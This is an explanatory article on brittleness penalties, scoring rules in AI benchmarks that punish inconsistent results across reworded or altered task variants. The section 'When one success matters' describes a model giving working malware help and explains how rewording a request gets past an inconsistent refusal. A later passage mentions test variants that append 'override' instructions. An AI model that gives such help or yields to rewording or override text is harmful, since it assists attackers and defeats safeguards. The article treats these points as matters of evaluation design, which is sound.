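# Brittleness Penalties in AI Evaluation: Scoring Systems That Punish Inconsistent Performance on Small Variations of a Task

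## What a brittleness penalty is

A brittleness penalty is a scoring rule that gives an AI system less credit when it solves one version of a task but fails a slightly changed version. Evaluators usually test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or jobs with known correct results, and report the percentage that a system gets right. Systems with different patterns of failure can get the same percentage. For example, a system that cannot do a tenth of the tasks at all scores 90%, and so does a system that can do nearly all of them but fails on one phrasing in ten. A brittleness penalty gives the second system a lower score than the first.

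Some brittleness penalties subtract points for inconsistency, and others withhold credit until the system has solved every version of a task. Either way, if two systems have the same average accuracy, the less consistent one scores lower. Evaluators use these penalties mainly because solving a task is weak evidence of the ability they want to test if the system fails after a trivial edit to the task.

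### Versions of one task

Consider a word problem of the kind found in school arithmetic tests, with its name, numbers and wording changed in turn.

| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 6 pencils. She gives 5 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 19 |
| New name | Omar buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 6 pencils. He gives 5 pencils to his brother. How many pencils does he have left? | 19 |
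| New numbers | Maya buys 7 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 8 pencils. She gives 9 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 47 |
| New wording | Pencils come 6 to a box, and Maya comes home with 4 boxes. If her brother gets 5 of the pencils, how many does she keep? | 19 |

The four rows form a *task family*, a group of versions that test the same ability and that a competent solver should handle equally well. Each row is a *variant*, and the top row is the *original version*, the one published or written first. A *perturbation* is the change that turns one version into another.

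Swapping Maya for Omar, or rewording the question, is a *meaning-preserving perturbation*, because the task and its correct answer stay the same. Changing the numbers is an *answer-changing perturbation*, because the same method (multiply, then subtract) now leads to a different correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation from Meta, adds typos, stray spaces and rewordings to existing benchmarks. It treats a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and nothing a solver needs is removed.

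The two kinds of perturbation expose different faults. A system that has memorised "19" will still be right when the name changes, and probably when the wording does, but it will fail when the numbers change. A system that calculates well but depends on familiar phrasing may cope with new numbers and fail on new wording. Deciding which variations a system "should handle alike" also takes some judgement. With 387 boxes of 46 pencils, the method would be the same but the multiplication would be harder, so a failure might show weak arithmetic rather than brittleness.

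A *run* is one attempt by a system at one variant. *Average accuracy* is the share of all runs that are correct, regardless of which families the failures belong to.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, arranged as 100 families of four versions each, and two systems each answer 90% of the questions correctly. System A solves every version in 90 families and none in the other 10. System B has an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Its chance of solving all four versions in a family is 0.9 to the fourth power, about 0.656, so it completes about 66 families.

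| Versions solved in a family | System A: families | System B: families (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 90 | 65.6 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 | 29.2 |
| 2 of 4 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 of 4 | 10 | 0.01 |

Both columns add up to 360 correct answers, but a rule that credits only complete families gives System A a score of 90 and System B a score of about 66. In the worst case, the 40 wrong answers would each fall in a different family, leaving only 60 complete. A system with 90% average accuracy on this benchmark can therefore have anywhere from 60 to 90 complete families.

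Research papers illustrate the same contrast with smaller examples. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) draw toy grids of ten questions in five pairs, where a model with eight correct answers may have answered both questions correctly in three pairs or four. In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) give the example of an average of 0.5, which can describe either a model that answers half the questions correctly in every version or one with an even chance of answering each question correctly.

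System A does not win under every scoring rule, though. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average over all versions, a strict score that requires solving every version, and a best-case score that requires solving only one. System B gets practically 100 on the best-case score because it solves almost every family in some version, while System A stays at 90. The best-case score is useful for finding out what a system might be capable of, whereas a brittleness penalty is meant for finding out what it will do dependably.

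### Variants and repeated runs

"Fails at random" could describe two kinds of inconsistency in System B. The first is inconsistency across repeated runs of one variant. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so an identically worded question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in the next. The second is inconsistency across variants. A system may respond to each exact wording the same way every time, yet respond differently to different wordings. Here, *brittleness* means only the second kind, a tendency to succeed on some variants in a family and fail on others.

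Running the 400 questions once cannot show which of these problems System B has. If an evaluator repeated the whole test and System B failed the same 40 questions, the likely cause would be the differences between variants. If it failed different questions, the likely cause would be chance within the runs.

Some published tests repeat the same question, while others vary its wording. *BrainBench* (2026) runs each of its commonsense questions ten times and defines consistency as the share of questions answered correctly all ten times. A model can reach 80% accuracy but only 50% consistency on that measure, even though the wording never changes. Faghih and colleagues instead turned off the random choice of words and varied the phrasing, testing 13 models on four benchmarks. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 percentage points, while the answers to up to 23% of questions changed between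 right and wrong. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so they treat the instability they measured as an upper limit on what the perturbations caused.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools over many steps. It uses "consistency" for repeated runs under identical conditions and "robustness" for rephrased instructions, rearranged data and faulty tools. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the same group submitted to the US standards institute, recommends that evaluators test both. It describes two models with identical accuracy, one that fails on the same tasks in every run and one that fails on different tasks each time. This is the same contrast as between System A and System B, but across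 runs instead of variants.

### One idea under many labels

Researchers rarely call these rules "brittleness penalties" and use other names instead. Goliakova and colleagues, who reorder the options of multiple-choice questions, use "worst accuracy" for the rule that credits a family only when every version is correct. Faghih and colleagues call it "reliable capability", and it is "effective accuracy" in *UGMathBench* (2025), a collection of undergraduate mathematics problems in several randomised versions. Johnson and Marasović call it "consistency" and call the task family a "bundle". *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) uses the name "Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy" for a rule that scales down a model's ordinary accuracy according to how inconsistent its answers are.

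The labels mean different things, and "consistency" is the most misleading of them. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), a consistency score measures only how far the answers within a set agree, from 0 when they all differ to 1 when they are all the same, whether or not they are correct. System A could earn full marks on its ten failed families by giving the same wrong answer four times in each. When a perturbation changes the correct answer, raw agreement can even be a sign of failure. A system that answers "19" to all four pencil problems gets a perfect consistency score but has the third one wrong.

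The terms "robustness" and "reliability" need the same care. Rabanser and colleagues build an overall reliability score from several parts. The part for rephrased instructions is accuracy on the rephrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Systems A and B, each expected to score 90% on both originals and variants, would both get about 1. That part is therefore not a brittleness penalty in the sense used here, although the part that measures repeated success or failure on the same task does reward steadiness.

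### Early history, 2018 to 2022

Testing with near-identical pairs is older than AI evaluation. Linguists use minimal pairs, two words that differ in a single sound, to find out which sounds matter in a language. In machine learning, much of the early work measuring flipped answers used images. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, took 1,000 photographs and shifted or resized each by one pixel, too little for a person to notice. In some set-ups, the chance that an image-recognition network would change its answer approached 30%. That figure came from photographs shrunk and placed on a black background. With ordinary cropping, two standard networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, changed their answers in roughly 5 to 14% of cases.

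A year later, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gave the flip a standard measure. The paper released ImageNet-P, a collection of short image sequences in which a photograph gradually tilts, brightens, slides or changes size. For most of the sequences, "flip probability" is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different answers. ResNet-18, a common network of the time, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the image changed size. The "flip rate" divides a network's flip probability by that of an older network, AlexNet, because some perturbations are harder than others. Both measures cover only stability, so a network that called a toucan a pelican in every frame would have a flip probability of zero. In work on language models, a *flip* more often means a change from correct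 to wrong, or from wrong to correct.

Contrast sets made correctness a requirement. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked specialists to make small edits to existing test questions, usually so that the right answer changed. One original question pairs two photographs with the true statement that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the statement false. A model earned credit for "contrast consistency" only if it got the original and all its edited versions right. On NLVR2, the dataset this example comes from, the tested model scored 76.4% on the original test, 61.1% on the edited questions and 30.1% on contrast consistency.

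Harder questions do not seem to explain much of this. On the four datasets where the researchers also tested people, human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited questions, while model scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2. The film-review dataset, IMDb, is easy to compare with System B because each family has one original and one edited review. The model scored 93.8% on originals and 84.2% on edits. If its errors on the two had been independent, it would have classified both reviews correctly in about 79% of pairs; it did so in 77.8%.

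*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language systems that borrows from software engineering. It separates invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, from directional tests, where it should move in a known direction or at least not move the wrong way. For example, replacing one place name with another in a message to an airline should not change a model's estimate of how positive the message is. Across five sentiment-analysis models, three of them commercial products, such swaps changed the result in 6.4 to 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase like "You are lame" should not make a model rate a message as more positive, but for one of the commercial products it did so 34.6% of the time. CheckList produces a table of failure rates for developers to work through, rather than a single penalised score.

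In 2022, worst-case scoring became part of a large general evaluation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which compared 30 language models on accuracy, robustness and several other measures. For the robustness score, the evaluators altered each question with misspellings, different capitalisation and similar small changes, and kept the model's worst result across the altered versions. They also used contrast sets for two of the datasets. Accurate models tended to be robust, but there were exceptions. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, the third most accurate model, TNLG v2, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% under worst-case scoring.

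## Why punish success that does not survive small changes

Systems A and B both answer 90% of the questions correctly, but a rule that credits a family of variations only when every answer in it is correct gives A a score of 90 and B about 66. Evaluators defend that gap with arguments about validity, use and safety engineering. These arguments rest on different premises, so a penalty that suits one purpose can be wrong for another.

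### What one correct answer is evidence of

An evaluator asks a model how many pencils Maya has left to find out whether it can solve arithmetic word problems in general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes the questions in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. *Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is how well a score supports claims about the underlying ability. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed drew any questions at random from a defined set, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets.

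According to the validity argument, a correct answer supports a claim about the whole class of tasks only if the system used a method that works across the class. If the system fails a variant that such a method would have handled, it probably got the original right another way, perhaps by remembering the answer (researchers have found signs of this in mathematics benchmarks) or by relying on an accidental cue.

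Shortcut learning is reliance on accidental cues. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the ordinary test, since the moons were smaller. Each perturbation rules out a particular shortcut. Moving the shapes defeats the position rule, and resizing them defeats the pixel count.

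Geirhos and colleagues also describe failures of this kind outside toy problems. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. A system that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify each scan's hospital, for instance by a metal token in the image, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

School exams don't need to ask every question several ways because examiners know the mistakes that pupils tend to make. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for people is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. In its tests on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, models often answered the standard questions correctly without understanding the concept.

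How much should one failed variant count? Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a system knows the general method for the pencil problem and a 20% chance that it has memorised the answer. The method works on any version 95% of the time. Memorising always works on the original but gives only a 10% chance of getting the version with new numbers right. If the system solves the original and fails the new numbers, the chance that it knows the method is

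(0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.9) ≈ 17%.

If the system solves both the original task and the variant, the chance that it has a sound method is about 97%. But if the method works only 70% of the time because the system makes slips, a system that solves the original and fails the variant still has about a 48% chance of having the method. The validity argument is therefore strong when a competent solver would almost never fail the variant, but it weakens considerably as such failures become more common.

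A system can also fail a variant when it has the ability but does not use it. It might misread "Pencils come 6 to a box" and never attempt the right calculation. Psychologists and linguists call this a failure of performance rather than competence.

Passing every variant also doesn't prove that a system has the ability being tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out part of what it is supposed to cover. For example, a system can get all four pencil problems right without reading the words if it multiplies the first two numbers it finds and subtracts the third. To catch it, the family would need a version in which Maya's brother gives her five pencils.

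The argument also applies only to claims about general ability. If a help desk gets the same fifty questions, word for word, every day, a system that has memorised the answers will serve it well.

### Failures that users can plan around

Most users word their requests less predictably. Romanou and colleagues note that real requests contain typos and alternative phrasings that clean benchmarks leave out. A customer may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", for example. The argument from use starts from this variety and also assumes that people choose which tasks to give a system and can avoid its weak areas only if they know where those are.

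A small cost model shows what this is worth. Take having a person do the work as the zero point. Each success by the system gains *v*, say $4 of saved labour, and each failure costs *c*, say $20 to put right. If the user recognises that a request falls in the system's weak area and gives it to a person instead, the cost is *k*, say $1 for spotting and redirecting it. System A fails on a tenth of all requests, and suppose the user knows which ones. System B's failures could come anywhere. Over 100 requests:

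- System A is worth 90*v* − 10*k* = $350.
- System B is worth 90*v* − 10*c* = $160.

The difference is 10(*c* − *k*), or $190. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| User knows A's weak area; a failure costs $20 | $350 | $160 |
| User does not know A's weak area; a failure costs $20 | $160 | $160 |
| User knows A's weak area; a failure costs $1 | $350 | $350 |
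| User knows A's weak area; a failure costs $50 | $350 | −$140 |

The systems are worth the same if the user does not know A's weak area, or if a failure costs no more than avoiding it. If a failure costs more than $36, nine times the value of a success, the user is better off with no system than with B.

Users rarely know the weak area perfectly. If the user recognises only six of the ten bad requests, A's value falls to $274. Each good request that the user wrongly redirects lowers A's value by another $5 (the lost $4 gain plus the $1 cost of redirecting). After 23 such mistakes per 100 requests, A is worth less than B.

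Some evidence suggests that an AI's failures can do more harm than its successes do good. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients. The nurses did 53 to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These figures compare the extremes, so they do not measure the harm from an average failure.

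People can also learn to work around a weak area. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants played a combat game with AIs that researchers had rigged to fail in particular situations. One AI failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the fault used their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019) that the simplicity and randomness of an AI's error pattern both affected how well people understood it and how well the team did. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) concludes that developers may get better team results by improving an AI on the cases where people will accept its answer, even if it gets worse on the cases people will solve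 themselves.

Finding the weak areas can be slow, however. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI system to a bridge whose spans are the gaps between tasks the model can do. Suppose the bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, and the long ones are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a user's next task is more likely to fall in a large gap than a small one. Halving every span makes the bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. A user who knows where the long spans are can avoid them, and so benefit from a tool that would otherwise be too risky to use. In Gans's model, gaining that knowledge takes a lot of experience when tasks differ in many ways.

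People often misjudge which tasks a model will do well. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that people judged from a model's answer to a single question how it would do on others, but the models' abilities did not follow the pattern they expected. As a result, when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people choose to give them.

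*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that users shy away from surprising failures. In the experiment, 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five, but it did not differ significantly between failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and failures on complex ones (25 cents). Both patterns were about equally easy to notice, so the experiment compared two systems like A and did not test whether people would pay less for B.

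The cost model also exposes a weakness in the penalties. System A earns its extra $190 only because the user can recognise its weak area, and a score based on complete families does not measure that. A system that fails ten families scores 90 whether those families all involve percentages, which makes them easy to avoid, or have nothing obvious in common.

Asking the same question in several wordings can help with System B but not with System A. If B's failures are independent, the majority answer from three wordings is right 97.2% of the time, and from five wordings 99.1% of the time. With five wordings, B would be worth about $379 per 100 requests before the cost of the extra queries, which is more than A. This works best when the user can compare the answers before acting. It is little use when the system issues refunds or deletes files, because the first attempt takes effect.

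### What aviation and nuclear engineering add

Engineers have long looked beyond average performance when a failure could do serious harm. The argument from safety engineering depends on the assumptions that an average hides what matters in such work, that AI systems are starting to do it, and that the methods used for aircraft and reactors also apply to AI.

Rabanser and colleagues make the case by surveying standards in several industries. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and manufacturers test equipment under extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. The standards grade failures from minor to catastrophic and set the strictest limits for the worst, with a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nuclear safety systems must act reproducibly and within tight time limits. Rabanser and colleagues turn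 these practices into reliability measures for AI agents. In their tests, the agents' reliability improved much more slowly than their accuracy. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use.

The principle carries over to AI agents better than the guarantees do. As Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, classical reliability engineering needs a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and a fixed set of operating conditions. AI agents have none of these yet. An agent may reach the right result by unsafe means, and it may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody foresaw.

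A 400-question benchmark also can't show that a system's failure rate is anywhere near one in a billion. Even if the system answered every question correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the four versions in a family tend to pass or fail together, the test is closer to 100 independent questions, and the limit rises to about 3%.

Most brittleness penalties also don't account for severity. A misspelt name and a deleted database each count as one failure, whereas an aviation engineer would set separate limits for the two. A test borrowed from safety engineering would vary the conditions and record how bad each failure was.

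### When average accuracy is enough

If failures do little harm and are easy to spot, average accuracy is the right measure. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant can delete the bad ones, and it hardly matters whether they come in clusters. In the cost model, Systems A and B are worth the same when a failure costs $1. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that the standard should rise with autonomy, since a system that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a good assistant but unfit to work alone.

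But this holds only if checking is very cheap. Suppose the user checks all 100 of System B's answers, catches every failure and has a person do those tasks instead. B is then worth $360 minus the cost of the checks. It matches System A's $350 only if each check costs 10 cents. At $1 a check, B is worth $260. The nurses' results also suggest that people do not always catch misleading answers, even in their own field.

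Another objection is that accurate enough systems will be consistent anyway, because a system that is always right never varies. The gap between A and B shrinks as accuracy rises. At 99% average accuracy, a system like B would complete about 96 of 100 families, compared with 99 for a system like A. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as scores on the old ones approach the maximum.

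### Comparing systems with people

People are inconsistent too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pupil who learns a chapter by heart and outscores a classmate who understands it, because the exam rewards recall. They also note that people recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, although unfamiliar surroundings affect people's judgements much less than those of neural networks. If a competent person would also complete only 66 of the 100 families, a score of 66 is little evidence that something is wrong with System B.

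This is a good reason to test people on the same variants. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any human baseline, and an ordinary baseline would not be enough. Gardner and colleagues found that human scores dropped less than model scores on edited questions, but an accuracy drop does not show how often the same person gets one version right and another wrong. Measuring that is awkward because someone who has just solved the original will recognise the next version, so evaluators would have to space the versions out over time. Giving the versions to different people avoids this problem but cannot show whether any one person is consistent.

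A human baseline matters a great deal to the argument about use and less to the argument about validity. The zero point in the cost model is a person doing the work, so if that person also makes costly mistakes, a system's failure is a smaller loss by comparison, and the gap between A and B narrows. The argument about validity changes less because a system's memorised answer is not evidence of understanding, even if people memorise answers too. But if competent people often fail a variant, it may be harder than the original, and a system's failure on it is then weaker evidence of a shortcut.

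### When one success matters

A brittleness penalty can understate the risk from a dangerous capability. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can help someone write malware, using four wordings of each request, and the model has an independent 30% chance of giving working help with each wording. It has a 0.8% chance of helping with all four, so a rule that requires every version to succeed gives it almost no credit. But it has a 76% chance of helping with at least one, and this is the better guide to the risk because someone who wants the malware can keep rewording the request.

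Dependable performance, meaning what a system does across the requests it will actually get, is therefore different from capability, meaning what it can do under favourable conditions. Princeton University's comment to the US standards institute quotes the institute's draft guidance, which allows for both by saying that assessments of serious risks may focus on the best or the worst case.

One success is good evidence of a capability when the result would be very hard to produce by luck, as with a program that works, and when the prompt did not supply it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a system that guesses has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries, so one correct answer proves little. A success also proves little if the prompt contained most of the answer.

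The strict rule becomes appropriate again when the evaluator is testing a safeguard instead of a capability. Success then means refusing, and a refusal that disappears when someone rewords the request offers little protection. The model in the example refuses 70% of individual requests but refuses all four wordings only 24% of the time, so someone who tries all four has a 76% chance of getting help at least once.

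## How variants of a task are made and checked

The arguments for penalising inconsistency all depend on the versions in a task family testing the same ability and being about equally hard. To ensure this, evaluators have to choose an original version, decide what must stay fixed, apply a perturbation, work out the correct answer to the new version, and check that the new version is fair. If they get one of these steps wrong, a sound system can look brittle.

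### Choosing an original and what to keep

Faults in an original usually carry over to its variants. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) covers three kinds: questions with more than one reasonable reading, wrong answer keys, and automatic graders that reject correct answers because of their format (accepting "4" but not "4.00", for instance). Difficulty also matters when choosing originals. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, because the best models already solved over 90% of the full collection.

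Evaluators decide what to keep fixed based on what they want to learn. They change the wording but keep the answer to test sensitivity to phrasing, and change the numbers but keep the method to test for memorised answers. Huang and colleagues also wanted to know whether models keep using a familiar method when it no longer works, so for one set of variants they changed the text only slightly, but enough to make the original method fail.

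The table applies seven common changes to the pencil problem, whose original answer is 19.

| Change | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Character and spacing noise | Maya buys 4 boxs of pen cils. | 19 |
| Format or option order | The question becomes multiple choice, and 19 moves from option B to option D. | 19, now option D |
| Paraphrase | Maya has 4 boxes with 6 pencils in each. How many remain after she gives her brother 5? | 19 |
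| Template with new values | Maya buys 7 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 9. | 47 |
| Irrelevant clause | Three of the pencils are slightly shorter than the rest. | 19 |
| Reordered premises | Maya gives her brother 5 pencils. They come from the 4 boxes she has just bought, which held 6 pencils each. | 19 |
| Edit that needs another method | Maya gives her brother 5 pencils *from each box*. | 4 |

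### Applying the change

Noise is the easiest change to automate. In the default settings that Romanou and colleagues use, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo. The typo program leaves equations unchanged, since one wrong symbol could change the task. Another setting gives each character a 10% chance of being followed by one to ten extra spaces, and a third adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks to both ends of the question.

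Format changes alter the layout but keep every word and number. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question takes slightly more care, because the evaluator has to update the answer key to the correct option's new letter. The evaluator also has to rewrite options such as "both A and B", which otherwise stop making sense.

Evaluators usually use a language model to write paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each question in three ways, by changing the vocabulary, by changing the sentence structure, and without any rule. A model asked for a drastic rewording may produce a mild one. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) therefore labels each paraphrase by how many characters changed rather than by the strength requested.

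Templates give the evaluator much more control. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 variants from each. Their method would turn the pencil problem into something like this:

- **Text:** [Name] buys *x* boxes of pencils. Each box holds *y* pencils. [Name] gives *z* pencils to [relative]. How many pencils does [name] have left?
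- **Ranges:** *x* from 2 to 9, *y* from 4 to 12, *z* from 2 to 20.
- **Condition:** *z* is no larger than *xy*, so that nobody gives away pencils they do not have.
- **Answer:** *xy* − *z*.

A program then picks values at random, discards any that break the condition and computes the answer. If three friends then shared the remaining pencils equally, the template would also have to require that *xy* − *z* be divisible by three. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that none of the original values remained in the template, to catch any number that someone had forgotten to turn into a variable. They also confirmed that the original values met the conditions and gave the original answer.

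*GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a system that generates new variants each time an evaluator runs the test, changing the meaning of the questions as well as their surface details. A model is therefore less likely to have seen the questions in training. However, people validated only the three sets released with the paper, not the variants the system generates later.

An irrelevant clause has to look as if it belongs in the problem without affecting the answer. In an example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The correct total is 190, but two of the models tested subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) builds such clauses from sentence templates, some on the problem's topic and others unrelated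 to it, such as a clause about a character's shoe size.

Reordering works only if the problem does not depend on the order of its sentences. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, took GSM8K problems of at least five sentences, dropped those that could not be safely reordered, and rewrote the rest by hand to make 220 pairs. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. The rewritten version mentions the lost bills only near the end, so a solver has to go back and subtract them at the start. All four models solved the original and failed this version.

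Edits that make a problem require a new method are the hardest to write. Huang and colleagues recruited 12 doctoral students, who wrote one such edit for each of 279 original problems, along with one that the old method could still solve. In one original, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that they were sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify, so the answer is 1/36.

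The second edit is a control. A model that fails only when the method changes may be applying a remembered method without checking that it fits, or it may find the new problem too hard. Huang and colleagues say edits that change the method demand more skill. Under the definition of a task family used here, a problem edited this way does not belong in the same family as its original, because even a competent solver might not handle the two equally well.

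### Marking the answers

When a perturbation preserves the task's meaning, the evaluator can reuse the original answer key. The evaluator can also find inconsistency without a key. If a system answers 19 to one wording of the pencil problem and 23 to another, at least one answer is wrong.

A perturbation meant to change the answer needs a new answer key, and the new answer should differ from the old one. Randomly chosen values can produce the same answer. For example, five boxes of five pencils, with six given away, also leave 19, so a system that had memorised "19" would pass. Huang and colleagues made sure the answer changed in both of their sets.

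It also helps to record which wrong answer a system gives. If a variant has seven boxes of eight pencils with nine given away, the correct answer is 47. An answer of 46 looks like an arithmetic slip, while 19, the answer to the original problem, suggests that the system has memorized the original. If only a name had changed, 19 would still be correct, so variants that change the answer need separate marking from those that don't.

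A system may repeat the old answer without having memorised it, though. On the edits that needed a new method, old answers made up less than 10% of the errors for 15 of the 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested. When they read the responses, they found only one case in which a model had repeated its solution to the original problem word for word. More often, the model had overlooked the changed condition and solved the original problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of its 20 attempts at the round-table edit, and about 30% of its wrong attempts reduced the problem to the original.

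A new wrong answer doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a system can remember a method and apply it to new numbers. In the last row of the table, multiplying and then subtracting gives 19. If the edit also changed the numbers, the same mistake would give an answer that wasn't in the original, and only the written working would reveal that the system had reused a remembered method.

Some variants deliberately have no answer. For example, Golsefid removes essential information or adds an impossible premise, so the right response is to point out the problem. A language model grades these responses from 0, for confidently giving a number, to 1, for clearly rejecting or flagging the question. Ordinary marking would instead reward a system for giving the answer to the original question.

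### How variants go wrong

The most common worry is that a variant is harder than its original. Sometimes this is deliberate. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, added another price drop to a question about the cost of a phone call, and reported results for these longer problems separately. It can also happen by accident. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the main GSM-Symbolic variants had larger numbers than the originals.

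A variant can be harder than the original task even if the answer is the same. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) prompts a model to write a long, distracting document that makes a problem harder without changing its answer. Irrelevant material can hinder people too. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 study by Harp and Mayer in which interesting but irrelevant details made people worse at recalling a passage's main ideas and at solving related problems. Chen and colleagues note that putting a logic problem's premises in random order also makes it harder for people, who have to keep looking back for the next step.

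The choice of variants can also exaggerate brittleness. To speed up their rewriting, Chen and colleagues used a program that tried different sentence orders until a language model failed. They could then use that order if it preserved the answer. The resulting benchmark can show that some orders cause failures, but it probably overstates how much a typical reordering would hurt performance.

Other perturbations make the question itself unclear. Romanou and colleagues found that splitting or altering "greater than" could change a question's logic, and that deleting "of" or "to" could make a relation between quantities ambiguous. An added clause about money can also create ambiguity if family members in the problem might share the money. Golsefid appends conflicting instructions, which at the strongest levels include commands such as "override", and still counts the original answer as correct.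 That is reasonable if the system should treat the addition as an attack, but a user who wanted to change the task might write something similar.

Variants can also be too easy. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may smooth out awkward wording when it paraphrases, or write in a style that is easier for other models. A system could then pass every paraphrase and still fail on wording that people actually use. Chen and colleagues found that their rewriting sometimes helped a model solve a problem it had failed in the published order.

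### Checks and what they miss

Programs can check some properties of a variant exactly. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 mechanical changes to competition problems, such as reversing the order of the words or weaving two problems together. They told the model how to undo each change and used a program to confirm that the original text could be recovered. They argue that this avoids the problems with changing the numbers, which tests arithmetic as well as reasoning, and with having models write the variants, which may introduce errors.

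Full recovery shows that no information was lost, but the solver must now decode the text as well as solve the problem. Golikov and colleagues describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper. Even so, a failure on one of these variants could come from either step.

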